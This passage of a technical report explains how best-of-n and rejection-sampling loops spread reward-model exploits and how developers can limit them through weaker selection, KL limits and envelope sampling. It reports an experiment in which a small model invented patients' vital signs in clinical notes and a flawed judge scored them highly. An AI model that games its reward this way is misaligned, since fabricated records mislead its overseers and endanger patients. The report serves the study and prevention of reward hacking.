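Developers can still use an audit's findings to repair the filter, but they should test the repair on new prompts. If they add the second measure itself to the filter, they need a different measure for later audits.

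### Limiting how hard the filter is pushed

Weaker selection makes an exploit spread more slowly, but it also slows improvement. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) notes that the chance of finding a rare exploit with best-of-n depends on how common it is and how many samples the developer draws. If 1% of outputs are exploits that outscore everything else, best-of-16 selects one 15% of the time and best-of-4 does so 4% of the time.

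For normally distributed scores, the best of 16 samples is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 1.03 for the best of 4. Drawing 4 samples instead of 16 cuts the exploits by almost three-quarters but loses about two-fifths of the gain in score. In the idealised calculation, a second round of best-of-4 raises both the exploits and the score gain to the best-of-16 level, so smaller rounds help only if the developer uses the extra checks between them.

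Lowering the threshold involves a similar trade-off. Suppose a lower threshold in the worked example keeps 30% of ordinary outputs, 70% of good ones and 95% of exploits. The good share then peaks at 84% in round 5, with 13% exploits. With the original threshold, it peaked at 83% in round 2, with 9% exploits. The lower threshold gives the developer more time to notice the problem but hardly changes the best result. It helps more when the highest scores are especially unreliable.

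Soft best-of-n selects a candidate at random with probability proportional to exp(s × score), where s sets how strongly it favours high scores. Suppose there are eight candidates, of which one is an exploit that scores 3, two are good answers that score 2 and five are ordinary answers that score 0. Standard best-of-8 always selects the exploit. With s = 1, soft selection picks the exploit about 50% of the time, one of the good answers 37% and one of the ordinary answers 13%.

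The right selection strength depends on the errors in the scores. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested soft selection on models that control robots and found only a modest benefit. No single strength was best for both safety and task success under every type of error. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proposes HedgeTune, which uses a sample scored by the true reward to find the strength, or number of samples, at which the true reward peaks. Both papers studied selection without fine-tuning. In a training loop, the best setting could change every round, so one calibration may not be enough.

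Mixing in original data limits how far the policy can move, but how much this helps depends on the data's quality, as the worked example showed. A literature search found no experiment that varied the share of original data in a language-model loop with a flawed reward model, so the right share is unknown.

A KL limit restricts the policy's total movement more directly. In rejection sampling, a developer can measure the divergence at several points during fine-tuning and stop when it reaches the limit. Aouad and colleagues recommend raising the limit only in proportion to the logarithm of the number of preference comparisons. Their formula doesn't give a starting limit, because it depends on how far the comparisons generalise to new prompts, which developers don't know.

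The best-of-n law of Gao and colleagues suggests that a developer who is unsure where the true reward peaks should stop early rather than late. Stopping at half the KL divergence of the peak achieves 91% of the maximum gain, while continuing to twice the peak's divergence leaves 83%. A limit that is far too tight can lose much of the gain, however, and Beigi and colleagues note that KL penalties often reduce the gains from training.

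### Envelope sampling

Weaker selection leaves the filter's errors in place. Envelope sampling, which Dandapanthula and colleagues introduced in October 2026, is a way to choose the outputs that experts should label so that a developer can correct those errors. It has four steps:

1. Train a temporary policy against the current judge.
2. Draw outputs from that policy, accepting those that it considers unlikely more often than those that it considers likely.
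3. Have experts label the accepted outputs, and use the labels to correct the judge.
4. Train the original policy against the corrected judge.

The temporary policy generates outputs that the judge scores too highly but the original policy rarely generates. The acceptance rule keeps the most overrated ones from using up all the labels.

The name refers to a curve drawn over many possible policies. For each output, Dandapanthula and colleagues find the highest probability that any policy could give it if the true reward were within a chosen distance of the judge's score. If the temporary policy gives the output probability s, this maximum is

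s / (s + (1 − s)·e^(−βσ)),

where β is the strength of optimisation and σ is the largest error they allow for that output's score. Experts label outputs in proportion to these maximums. With βσ = 3, an output that is 50 times as likely as another under the temporary policy (50% compared with 1%) is less than six times as likely to receive a label.

The guarantee concerns regret, which is how far the final policy falls short of one trained directly on the true reward, after subtracting the KL penalty. If experts label outputs drawn from a distribution ρ, then

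regret ≤ (β/2) · C(ρ) · Var_ρ(h − r),

where h is the true reward and r is the corrected judge's score. C(ρ) is the largest factor by which any policy in the allowed range could make an output more common than it is under ρ. The envelope makes C(ρ) as small as possible. It therefore minimises part of an upper limit on regret, which is weaker than minimising regret itself.

The guarantee assumes that both the true reward and the corrected judge are close to the current judge. Dandapanthula and colleagues acknowledge that developers usually can't verify this. The theory also assumes that training changes probabilities exactly as in its equations, but real fine-tuning doesn't.

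The main experiment used a small language model to write clinical notes from conversations between doctors and patients. The judge scored the notes for completeness and gave credit for including vital signs. In one conversation, the doctor said only that the patient's vital signs looked normal. The model invented a blood pressure, heart rate, breathing rate, temperature and oxygen level, and the judge gave the note full marks.

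The experiment compared two judges, each corrected using just eight labelled notes. After training against them, the results were:

| Policy | Notes with at least three invented vital signs | Quality (0 to 1) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Untrained | 1.6% | 0.651 |
| Judge corrected on ordinary samples | 19.8% | 0.563 |
| Judge corrected on envelope samples | 1.0% | 0.658 |

Envelope sampling prevented the damage, but training against the corrected judge barely improved quality over the untrained model. Completeness, as scored by the original judge, also rose less, from 0.830 to 0.852, compared with 0.875 for the other trained policy.

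The size of the difference is uncertain. In the ordinary-sample group, one of the three runs produced 26 of the 38 notes with severe fabrication, and the 95% interval for the reduction is about 5 to 41 percentage points. Another language model, GPT-5.6 Terra, supplied the reference judgements, so the experiment does not show that physicians would have found the notes acceptable.

Dandapanthula and colleagues also tried a simpler method, labelling samples from the temporary policy without the special acceptance rule, and it did about as well on this task. Halfway through training, 1 of 192 notes contained severe fabrication with this method, compared with 4 with envelope sampling and 29 with ordinary samples. Both the simpler method and envelope sampling require an extra training run before the experts can label anything.

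The acceptance rule mattered in a simulation where the judge overrated four kinds of bad output by different amounts. The temporary policy concentrated on the most overrated kind, so the developer, working from its samples, corrected only that error. Reading only the top-scored outputs when checking a round can miss other errors in the same way, which is a reason to read random samples of the kept outputs as well.
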